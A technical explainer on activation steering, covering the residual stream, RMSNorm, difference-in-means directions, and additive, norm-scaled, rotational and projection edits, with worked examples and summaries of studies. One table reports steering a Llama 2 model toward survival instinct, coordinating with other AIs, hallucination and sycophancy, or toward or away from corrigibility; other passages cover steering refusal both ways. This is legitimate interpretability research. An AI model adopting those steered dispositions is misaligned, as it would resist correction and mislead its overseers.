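# Add, relative-add, rotate and project out: four ways to edit a language model's residual stream

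## What is the residual stream, and what does it mean to edit it?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it or rewriting the prompt. A few lines of code intercept the numbers that pass between the model's layers and alter them before the next layer uses them. Switching the code off restores the original model. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on this and closely related methods, whose uses include making answers more truthful or less toxic.

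Most of these methods start from a direction, a vector that represents the target behaviour. The code can add a fixed amount of the direction to the residual stream vector, add an amount proportional to that vector's length, rotate that vector towards or away from the direction, or remove the direction from it altogether.

### One running vector per token

A transformer, the architecture used in nearly all large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small network that works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing the vector.

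Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. Its value for one token at one layer is the hidden state, h, and a layer updates it in two steps:

h_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

Attention also uses the normalised states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

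So a block works from a normalised copy of the stream but adds its output to the original. Elhage and colleagues point out that anything a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The same is true of an outside edit, because later layers cannot distinguish a vector added by a researcher from one added by an attention block. However, Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete earlier content by writing its negative, and these might partly undo an edit too.

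The residual stream ranges from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) uses "activation" only for a single entry of the hidden state, which is one number at one token position, while steering papers generally use it for the whole vector.

### RMSNorm, and why the state gets longer

The "Norm" in the two equations is, in many current models, RMSNorm:

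RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) / n)

Here n is the number of entries in h, g is a learned vector of gains, one per entry, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm as a version of LayerNorm that takes less compute. LayerNorm, the older method, also subtracts the mean of the entries. They suspected that this subtraction contributed little to LayerNorm's success, and in their experiments models without it performed about as well and ran 7% to 64% faster. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, list Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 among the model families that use RMSNorm.

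Doubling h also doubles RMS(h), so their ratio doesn't change. The division gives every state length √n, and the gains then enlarge some entries and shrink others. A block therefore receives information about the state's direction but not its length, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The stream itself keeps its length, so how this affects an edit is a separate question.

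And that length tends to grow. If a block adds an update u, then

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2(h·u) + ‖u‖²

The last term is never negative, so the state shrinks only if the update points against h by enough to outweigh this term. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that a long run of such updates is unlikely in a space of many dimensions. If a state of length 1 receives a hundred updates of length 1, each at right angles to the current state, its final length is √101, or about 10. If every update points in the same direction as the state, the final length is 101. Real updates often point partly in the same direction as the state, since the block computes them from it.

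Vu and Nguyen plotted the norm at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that it rises with depth, which is consistent with the argument. *LayerRoPE* (2026) treats this growth as well known in models that normalise before each block. Figliolia and Millidge built an architecture that tracks the norm separately, and found that standard models in their comparison reached norms up to 120 times larger.

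Norms also differ between tokens at the same layer. A block has no access to these differences, so it can at best match the size of its output to the average norm. Its update may greatly change the direction of a state with a small norm but barely change the direction of one with a large norm.

### Behaviours as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that a concept, such as honesty, flattery or a cheerful tone, corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that how far a state extends along that direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. A related idea, superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. If that is right, an edit along one direction should affect the other concepts only a little.

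The hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a single direction is convenient but contested. Wehner and colleagues list rival proposals in which concepts form fuzzy clusters, circles or curved surfaces. No single direction captures a concept laid out on a circle, so all four edits would miss part of it. Successful steering along a direction is decent evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, but weaker evidence that it fully accounts for the behaviour.

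The usual way to find a direction is difference in means. To get one for honesty, a researcher collects hidden states while the model follows instructions to be honest, collects more while it follows instructions to lie, averages each set, subtracts, and scales the result to length 1:

d = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

Here m₊ is the average state with the behaviour and m₋ is the average without it. For example, in two dimensions, if the honest states are (5, 4) and (7, 6) and the dishonest ones are (1, 6) and (3, 4), the averages are (6, 5) and (2, 5). Their difference is (4, 0), and dividing by its length, 4, gives d = (1, 0). The second coordinate varies within each set, but it doesn't affect d because its average is 5 in both.

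Difference in means is a crude method, but it performed best in six of the seven papers Wehner and colleagues found that compared ways of extracting a direction. They also warn that the field has few unbiased comparisons. In one that they consider fair, by Im and Li, difference in means did best on multiple-choice questions and tied with trained classifiers on long answers, but it also reduced performance the most on examples that already showed the wanted behaviour.

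Not everyone scales the vector to length 1. The open-source Python library steering-vectors uses the raw mean difference by default, without rescaling it (*Advanced usage*). A multiplier of 2 in that library is a different size of edit from a strength of 2 on a unit vector, which matters when comparing numbers across papers.

### Splitting a state, and two tokens to try things on

Given d, any hidden state splits into a part along d and a remainder r at right angles to it:

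h = (h·d)d + r

The number h·d is the component along d. Divide it by the length of the state and the result is the cosine of the angle between h and d:

c = (h·d) / ‖h‖

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) calls this the concept score. It ranges from 1, when the state points exactly along d, to −1, when it points in exactly the opposite direction, and is 0 when the two are at right angles.

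Two made-up tokens show how the component and the score can differ, with d = (1, 0) as before. Token A has the hidden state (3, 4), of length 5, and token B has (30, 40), of length 50.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state h | (3, 4) | (30, 40) |
| Norm ‖h‖ | 5 | 50 |
| Component along d | 3 | 30 |
| Remainder r | (0, 4) | (0, 40) |
| Concept score c | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Angle to d | 53.1° | 53.1° |

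B could be a state from deeper in the model, or an unusually long one at the same layer. Measured by component, B has ten times as much of the behaviour as A, but their concept scores are equal. RMSNorm with all gains at 1 also maps both states to the same vector, (0.85, 1.13). Vu and Nguyen take this as a reason to treat direction rather than magnitude as what matters. The linear representation hypothesis, as usually worded, ties intensity to the magnitude along the direction, which fits the component better. Much of the disagreement over how to steer is about which of these two numbers an edit should control.

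The tokens here have only two dimensions, so the remainder is a single number. In a real model's hidden state, the remainder has thousands of dimensions and holds nearly everything else the model has computed about the text so far.

### The four operations

| Operation | Formula | Free parameter | Common names in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | h' = h + αd | α, the same length for every token | activation addition, vector addition, linear addition |
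| Relative-add | h' = h + ρ‖h‖d | ρ, a fraction of the state's own norm | norm-scaled addition |
| Rotate | h' = h − p + ‖p‖(cos φ · d + sin φ · b) | φ, the final angle to d within the plane; also the choice of plane | angular steering, spherical steering |
| Project out | h' = h − (h·d)d | none | directional ablation, orthogonal projection, vector rejection |

The rotation formula changes h only within the steering plane, a two-dimensional subspace that contains d. The vector b lies in this plane, has length 1 and is perpendicular to d. The vector p is the part of h that lies in the plane. The formula replaces p with a vector of the same length at angle φ from d. The rest of h stays the same, so the norm of h does too.

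Vu and Nguyen's version of angular steering uses one fixed plane for all tokens. Spherical steering uses the plane through d and the token's own state, so p equals h. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes the procedure as scaling the state to length 1, moving it along the unit sphere, and then restoring its original length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also describes it as changing the state's direction while preserving its magnitude.

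*Selective Steering* (2026) names vector addition, orthogonal projection and geometric rotation as the existing methods. Relative-add is a variant of addition, but it has its own row because it adds very different amounts to tokens A and B. People also combine operations. For example, the steering-vectors library has a built-in operator that removes the component along d and then adds a set amount back, so every token ends up with the same component along d.

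To use any of these formulas, one must also choose which layers and tokens to edit. Wehner and colleagues found that some methods edit a single layer and others edit many or all of them. Within a layer, an edit can change either the stream itself or the copy that a block reads. An edit to the stream carries forward to every later layer. Vu and Nguyen instead edit the copy, just after each normalisation, which changes what that one block receives and affects the stream only through the block's output.

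Methods differ in which tokens they edit, from every position in the text to only the last token of the prompt. Wehner and colleagues report that steering every generated token can work better but also does more harm to the model's other abilities. Some methods apply the edit case by case, for instance after checking the cosine between the state and the direction. Two papers that both report "activation addition" may therefore describe quite different experiments.

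### How researchers measure the damage

An edit strong enough to change behaviour can also wreck the text. Perplexity is the standard automatic check on fluency. It measures how surprised a model is by a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token))

P(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten options. Researchers use perplexity in two ways: they run the steered model on ordinary human text, or they have an unsteered model score what the steered one wrote. Either way, a sharp rise is a sign of a problem. A low value is less informative in the second case, because a sentence repeated over and over is predictable and so also has low perplexity.

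A coherence score fills some of that gap. A second language model, the judge, reads the steered output and rates whether it makes sense. The scale and the judge's instructions vary from paper to paper, so the scores are good for comparing methods within one study but not across studies.

Fluent text can still be wrong, so researchers also use capability tests. The most common is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. It tests knowledge and some reasoning, but not whether a model can write a page of sensible prose. Random guessing scores about 25%. Scores are less precise when the sample is small. Vu and Nguyen used a reduced version with 100 questions, on which a score of 70% has a standard error of between four and five percentage points.

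## What happens when a fixed vector is added?

Adding αd moves every hidden state the same distance in the same direction, but it turns a short state much further than a long one. Tokens A and B from the earlier example both start at 53.1° to d = (1, 0). With α = 5, A turns by more than 26° and B by about 4°.

| Edit | Token A | Norm of A | Angle of A to d | Token B | Norm of B | Angle of B to d |
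|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 53.1° | (30, 40) | 50 | 53.1° |
| α = 5 | (8, 4) | 8.94 | 26.6° | (35, 40) | 53.15 | 48.8° |
| α = −5 | (−2, 4) | 4.47 | 116.6° | (25, 40) | 47.17 | 58.0° |

The edit changes the component along d and leaves the remainder r alone, so the new angle θ' satisfies

tan θ' = ‖r‖ / (h·d + α)

For a small edit, the state turns by roughly α sin θ / ‖h‖ radians, where θ is the original angle between h and d. A state ten times as long turns about a tenth as far. A state at right angles to d turns the most, while one that already points along d hardly turns. The turn matters because the blocks' outputs depend on the state's direction but not its length.

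Subtraction is the same operation with a negative α. At α = −5, the component along d falls from 3 to −2 in A and from 30 to 25 in B. If d represents flattery, the edit reduces the flattery in B only slightly but pushes A past zero in the opposite direction. That direction might represent bluntness, or the model might never have learned to use it.

The edit adds the same vector however much of the behaviour is already present, so the strength α alone doesn't determine how the model ends up behaving. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) treats this as a major limitation. No single α works for both A and B. Removing the component exactly takes α = −3 for A and α = −30 for B. B also needs α = 50 to reach the angle that A reaches at α = 5, which is why some methods scale the strength by the norm.

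### "Love" minus "Hate"

Researchers were adding vectors to the internal states of image generators years before the method reached language models. Adding a "smile" vector to an image's internal code, for example, made the face in it smile. Early attempts with language models searched for a vector by gradient descent, the method used to train the models. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a vector from only two short prompts, with no training.

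In one experiment, the researchers used GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They ran the word "Love" through it and recorded the residual stream just before layer 6, then did the same with "Hate" and subtracted the second recording from the first. They multiplied the difference by 5 and added it to the residual stream at the first few tokens of a new prompt, "I hate you because". The ordinary model continued with an insult, and the steered model continued with "you're a wonderful person".

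The demonstrations were chosen from several completions, so a single example proves little. The counts are more convincing. With a vector for weddings, more than 90% of completions were about weddings, compared with about 2% without it. The vector also lowered the model's perplexity on sentences about weddings. But an hour of trying did not produce a vector that made the model write in French.

The method's results were weaker on later benchmarks. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector cut the toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101 on one set of prompts. On posts from the message board /pol/, it cut the score only from 0.323 to 0.305, and the perplexity of the generated text rose from 19.3 to 48.0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that other methods do better on both.

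### Why a pair works better than one prompt

Adding the "Love" vector alone, even at twice the strength, gave rather unloving text. Subtracting "Hate" fixed this, and subtracting the vector for a blank space also helped. Because a blank space isn't the opposite of love, the subtraction must do something besides sharpening the contrast.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, offer an explanation. Hidden states don't spread evenly around zero. They share a large common offset, which has nothing to do with any particular behaviour:

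h = (amount of behaviour) × f + b + noise

Here f is the vector for the behaviour and b is the offset. Suppose b is (0, 10), the state for "Love" is (2, 10) and the state for "Hate" is (−2, 10). Adding the "Love" state alone adds a vector of length 10.2, but its love component has length only 2. Subtracting the "Hate" state from the "Love" state removes the offset and leaves (4, 0).

Researchers can build a vector without an opposite concept by averaging the states from a set of example texts and subtracting the average over general training text. One study did this in GPT-2-XL with fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then checked which vocabulary words each vector matched best. Without the subtraction, all three genres gave almost the same words, including "enormous", "massive" and "immense". With it, the fantasy vector matched "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

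The subtraction also improved steering. On six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, vectors with the offset removed raised the accuracy of GPT-J-6B, an older open model, from 29.2% to 45.7% at one layer. But the gain didn't appear at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would appear. Jorgensen and colleagues only suggest that paired prompts work by cancelling the offset. The result with the blank space fits that suggestion well.

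The subtraction also exactly cancelled the state of the marker token that began every GPT-2 prompt in these experiments. A token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the marker's state was identical in both prompts. Without the subtraction, the edit would have added a multiple of that state to the start of every new prompt.

### Contrastive activation addition

A vector from a single pair of prompts also picks up accidental differences between them, such as length or wording. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one matching the behaviour and the other matching its opposite. They recorded the state at the answer letter and subtracted within each pair before averaging.

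They then added this one vector to every token after the user's prompt, whereas Turner and colleagues had added a different vector at each of a few positions. Most later work on steering by addition uses a single vector in this way.

They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. The table gives results for six of them in the 13-billion-parameter model. Each score is the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour.

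| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

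Adding the vector raised five of the six scores, by 0.17 to 0.28. Subtracting it lowered those five by only 0.02 to 0.12, although the edit was the same size. The sycophancy score fell slightly whether the vector was added or subtracted. But on open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated all seven behaviours as moving in the intended direction, so the multiple-choice test may be a poor measure of sycophancy.

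The vector also added to the effect of ordinary instructions. A system prompt asking for corrigible answers raised that score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93. Panickssery and colleagues kept the multiplier modest because larger ones made the text worse.

### How the added vector reaches the output

Later layers could pick up the added vector through their attention blocks, their MLP blocks or both. Each head in an attention block computes weights, which determine how much each token counts, and values, which are the content it takes from those tokens. Steering could change either the weights or the values.

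Write aⱼ for the weight a head gives to token j, and W for the fixed matrix that turns a normalised state into the head's output. After an addition at every token, the head's output is

Σⱼ aⱼ W(g ⊙ hⱼ) / RMS(hⱼ + αd) + αW(g ⊙ d) × Σⱼ aⱼ / RMS(hⱼ + αd)

The second term comes directly from the added vector. Its direction, W(g ⊙ d), is the same for every prompt, and only its size varies. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) calls this the steering value vector.

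They measured each route by blocking it, using refusal as the test case. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, both towards refusing and towards answering. To block changes in the attention weights, they ran the model twice for each new token, first without steering and then with steering but using the attention weights from the first run. They did the same for the values. In separate tests, they removed only the added vector's direct contribution to the values or to the MLP inputs.

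| What they blocked | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.8 percentage points |
| All changes to values | 64.0 points |
| The vector's direct contribution to values | 47.0 points |
| The vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.2 points |

The losses add up to more than 100 because the routes overlap. An early head's changed output, for example, feeds into later MLPs.

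So steering changed refusal mostly by changing the content that heads pass on, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they attend to. This may be because a head's attention weights sum to 1. If every token carries the same added vector and the states have similar sizes, the formula gives about the same weighted average of that vector whatever the weights are. The weights could matter more when an edit covers only a few tokens, as it did in the GPT-2-XL experiments.

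Cheng and colleagues also converted the steering value vectors into the vocabulary words they promote. One head in the smallest model promoted synonyms of "forbidden". The heads produced readable value vectors even from some steering vectors that matched no meaningful words themselves. Another head wrote the negative of harm-related words, the kind of partial undoing that Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of in unsteered models.

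They then compared vectors from three methods, including difference in means. The vectors were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, yet they acted through largely the same connections. About 10% of the connections from the steered layer onwards recovered 85% of the effect. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they work differently.

These results cover one behaviour, and Cheng and colleagues steered each model at only one layer. They also did not examine the MLPs closely, although blocking the vector's direct effect on them weakened steering almost as much as blocking its direct effect on attention values.

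### What happens as the strength increases

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived how the output should change with α in a very simple model. The model's vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no words, and each context contains words from only one concept. A word's probability depends only on whether its concept matches the context. The model has learned these probabilities perfectly, and it turns a hidden state into word scores in a single step, with no later layers or normalisation.

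In this setting, the important quantity for each token z is

M(z) = average of ln p(z | context) with the concept − average of ln p(z | context) without it

A token has a high M if it is much more likely in contexts that show the concept. Adding α times the difference in means then changes the token's probability p(z) to

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

Here α multiplies the raw difference, which isn't scaled to length 1. As α increases, the exponential raises a token's probability while its M is above the current average and lowers it once the average exceeds its M.

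For example, suppose we steer a model towards joy when there are only three possible next words. "Ecstatic" has M = 2 and a starting probability of 1%, "happy" has M = 1 and starts at 9%, and "table" has M = 0 and starts at 90%.

| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

As the strength α increases, the probability of "happy" rises to about 32% and then falls, even though the word fits the concept of joy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and fall this way. Words outside the target concept peak at a lower strength than words inside it, so there is a useful range of strengths where concept words are favored but several of them are still likely. At higher strengths, the few tokens with the highest M take most of the probability. The peaks also depend on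 the context, so one fixed α can't be ideal for every prompt.

The probability of the concept as a whole rises with α along an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends. This might help explain the lopsided Llama 2 results, because a behaviour that starts out rare is near the flat bottom of the curve and has more room to rise than to fall.

The third prediction is about the model's cross-entropy on ordinary text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity. Near α = 0, its increase is

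ΔCE ≈ ½ α² × (average variance of M)

The formula has no linear term in α, so a small edit in either direction makes the average prediction slightly worse, and doubling a small α roughly quadruples the damage. The concept's probability, however, starts to change in proportion to α, so a small edit should shift it with relatively little damage. This is consistent with the wedding vector improving predictions on wedding text, because the formula averages over all the text the model learned from.

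In real transformers, normalisation and the many later layers change what happens at extreme strengths. If the edit covers every token, then as α grows, the state at the end of the model comes to point almost exactly along the added vector. Later blocks can't correct this, because they read normalised copies of the state and their outputs stay bounded. After the final normalisation, the model gives the same word probabilities for any prompt, so the damage levels off.

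In the GPT-2-XL experiments, a vector for anger still gave readable text at a coefficient of 2,000, while a vector for weddings ruined the text at 100. Turner and colleagues didn't know why. The number of tokens each vector covered may explain the difference. The anger vector covered only two, so most of the prompt's tokens kept their own states, whereas the wedding vector came from a whole sentence and covered most of the prompt.

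Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and medicine. The bumps appeared, and cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero before levelling off. Concept presence, which another language model judged from sampled answers, mostly followed the S-shape, except when punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the output was incoherent. In the theory, the tokens with the highest M take over. They did when the researchers steered at the final layer, but generally not when they steered at a middle layer.

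The simple model therefore predicts the right shapes, but it can't supply a value of α for a real model. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output starts to break down. One can then search below that point for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a chosen limit.

### Does steering write the variable the model itself uses?

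If adding a "past tense" vector makes a model answer in the past tense, the vector may have put the model into the state it normally enters for that task, or it may have pushed the answer toward the past tense in some other way. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) looked for a way to distinguish these two cases.

They first needed a case where they knew what the model was tracking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles in which a sequence of moves changes a state, and the model writes down the new state after each move. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model writes the current state, they found a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register, that carries this bit.

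Next, the researchers changed the bit inside the register and left the written text alone. If the model computes from the register, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits with the same number of dimensions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had given the model a state to work from and had not just forced a particular answer.

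The register edit adds a difference in means, restricted to the register subspace. So adding the right vector can set a variable the model uses.

They then tried an existing method on the same puzzle. Function Vectors are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads while a model performs a task correctly. Adding one produced the target state on 64.3% of new examples, not far below the register edit's 80%. But the two edits looked quite different:

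- The Function Vector update was 2.19 times larger than the matched register edit.
- The median cosine between the two was 0.254.
- Only 5.7% to 13.4% of the Function Vector's squared length lay inside the register subspace.

That share is small, but far larger than chance would predict. The stream has 3,584 dimensions, so a random vector would have only about 0.4% of its squared length in a given 16-dimensional subspace. Most of the Function Vector lay outside the register, but later layers might have converted it into the register's format, which Shih and colleagues don't rule out.

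Ordinary language tasks have no known register to compare with, so the researchers compared steering with the model's natural states. Qwen's task was to turn verbs into the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. They gave each model scrambled examples, which hid the task, and tried to restore the right answer by editing the state of the last prompt token. As a reference, they copied in the states from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

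| Edit at one layer | Qwen, share of reference effect | Llama, share of reference effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the natural state from a correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function Vector, scaled to the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function Vector, full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. So the steering that worked did not recreate the state the model would normally have had at that layer, and copying in that state did almost nothing.

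In Llama, the direction of this large added vector mattered, since other vectors of the same length had little effect or a negative one. In Qwen, three other meaningful vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the past-tense vector, producing 61% to 67% of the reference effect, and even a random one produced 17.5%. Success in Qwen was therefore poor evidence that the vector represented the past tense.

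The test covers only one task and one layer in each model, settings that Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. Function Vectors also differ from difference-in-means vectors, and a vector averaged over hundreds of contrasting pairs might come closer to the model's own variable. The natural state could be spread over several tokens or layers, in which case copying it at one point would fail even if the model relies on it.

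In another experiment, on two models and four language tasks, the researchers added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it soon afterwards removed the task-specific effect, which survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. The vector apparently had to stay in the stream to keep working. This fits the refusal results, where much of the effect came from later heads and MLPs reading the added vector directly.

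## Why scale the added vector to the length of the state?

Hidden states vary so much in length, or norm, that the same α may barely change one state but overwhelm another. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the norm rises from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 20 is therefore about 27% as long as the state at layer 22 and 11% as long at layer 24.

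Norms also differ between models. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), which compares steering across model families, notes that norms grow with model size. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, reports a norm of about 430 at layer 10 of a Qwen model compressed to 4-bit numbers, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models. Strengths of 40 to 60 in the compressed model therefore correspond to at most about 7 in the uncompressed one. The paper attributes the difference to compression, which is surprising because compression is supposed to approximate the same weights. Using α = 7 in the compressed model would give about an eighth of the intended strength relative to the norm.

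Relative-add avoids this by making the added vector a fixed fraction, ρ, of the state's own norm:

h' = h + ρ‖h‖d

### The new angle and the new length

Before the edit, the state has a component c‖h‖ along d and a remainder of length √(1 − c²)‖h‖ at right angles to it. The edit adds ρ‖h‖ to the component and leaves the remainder alone, so

‖h'‖² = (c + ρ)²‖h‖² + (1 − c²)‖h‖² = (1 + 2ρc + ρ²)‖h‖²

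The norm therefore grows by the factor √(1 + 2ρc + ρ²). Dividing the new component by the new norm gives the new concept score:

c' = (c + ρ) / √(1 + 2ρc + ρ²)

The original norm cancels out, so both results depend only on c and ρ. With ρ = 0.5, token A moves from (3, 4) to (5.5, 4) and token B from (30, 40) to (55, 40). Both end up at 36.0° to d and 1.36 times their original length.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a state is often nearly at right angles to d. Setting c = 0 gives a simple guide to what each ρ does:

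| ρ | Turn towards d | New concept score | Norm multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 1.005 |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45.0° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 56.3° | 0.83 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 71.6° | 0.95 | 3.16 |

As ρ grows, each further increase turns the state less and lengthens it more. No finite ρ turns it all the way to the direction of d.

Relative-add corrects for the length of the state but not for how much of the behaviour it already contains. At ρ = 0.5, a state with c = 0 turns by 26.6°, while A and B, with c = 0.6, turn by 17.1°. Subtraction has the same limit. Setting ρ = −0.6 removes the component along d from both A and B, which no single α can do, but this works only because their concept scores are equal. A token with c = 0.2 would end up with a negative component along d.

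A positive ρ makes the state longer unless the state already points well away from d, and this growth compounds when several layers are edited. If ten layers in a row each apply ρ = 0.1 to a state that starts at right angles to d, the state turns by 49° and ends up 1.52 times as long, ignoring what the layers themselves add. Whether the extra length does harm depends on how later layers use it.

### Each token's norm or the layer's average?

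Papers use "scaling by the norm" for two different edits. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale the vector to each token's own norm, as in the formula above. Other researchers measure the average norm at a layer once and add the same fraction of that average to every token. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) writes this version as

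α = ρ × (average norm at the layer)

where the average covers states from text without the concept. This is ordinary addition with α in a more useful unit. It adjusts for differences between layers and models, but not between tokens. If A and B were the only tokens at a layer, the average norm would be 27.5, and ρ = 0.5 would give:

| Scale | Length added to A | A's new angle | A's growth | Length added to B | B's new angle | B's growth |
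|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token's own norm | 2.5 | 36.0° | 1.36 | 25 | 36.0° | 1.36 |
| Layer average | 13.75 | 13.4° | 3.44 | 13.75 | 42.4° | 1.19 |

Real states at one layer are usually much closer in length than A and B, at least at the last token. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* measured last-token norms on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in eight models. In the later layers, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean in the four main models and at most 14.6% across all eight. At a layer with a spread of 8.5%, the layer-average version with ρ = 0.5 turns a state at right angles to d by about 25° if the state is one standard deviation longer than average, and by about 29° if it is one standard deviation shorter. Scaling by each token's own norm would turn both by about 27°, so the choice between the two versions hardly matters here.

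Scaling can matter a lot at the first token of the text. In many models, a few enormous entries give this token's state a far larger norm than any other. Scaling the added vector to that norm makes it large enough to turn this state as far as any other. Many attention heads put most of their weight on the first token when no other token is relevant, so turning its state could disrupt all of them.

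Scaling by the layer average barely changes the first token's direction, but including that token in the average makes the edit too strong for the others. With 99 tokens of norm 50 and a first token of norm 5,000, the average norm is 99.5. At ρ = 0.5, every ordinary token then receives a vector about as long as its own state. Leaving the first token out of both the edit and the average avoids these problems.

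*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses yet another scale, the length of the average state. This can be shorter than the average length of the states, because states that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, the states (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both have length 5, but their average, (0, 4), has length 4.

Researchers can also keep α as the setting and report the ratio next to it. At each layer, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives all behaviour vectors the same length, which makes α comparable between behaviours. Because α still isn't comparable between layers or models, the paper also reports the size of each edit relative to the typical state.

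### Does one ρ work everywhere?

Xenos and colleagues steered three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each at a single layer. They tried every ρ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the best score. Two of their tests were TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common false answers, and AxBench, which tests whether steering can bring concepts such as fishing or dog training into an answer while keeping it fluent and relevant. For difference-in-means vectors, the best strengths were:

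| Model | TruthfulQA | AxBench, median of 50 concepts | AxBench, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.0 |

So scaling the added vector to the length of the state did not give one strength setting that suited both models. Even a fixed correction for each model wouldn't work, because Gemma needed a weaker edit than Llama on TruthfulQA but a stronger one on the typical AxBench concept.

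Some of this variation comes from the vectors. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that removes the variation a vector shares with other concepts. With their vectors, 37 of the 50 AxBench concepts in Llama did best at a ρ between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 16 for plain difference in means. Another 16 concepts did best at 0.1 with the plain vectors. For some of these, the vector may never have produced the concept, so the weakest edit scored best because it did the least damage.

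A ρ that works well for one reply can also be too strong for a long conversation. In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the researchers chose the settings on the first reply and kept them. With difference-in-means vectors, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 36% to 10% as the model began repeating itself. With the filtered vectors, it fell from 93% to 80%.

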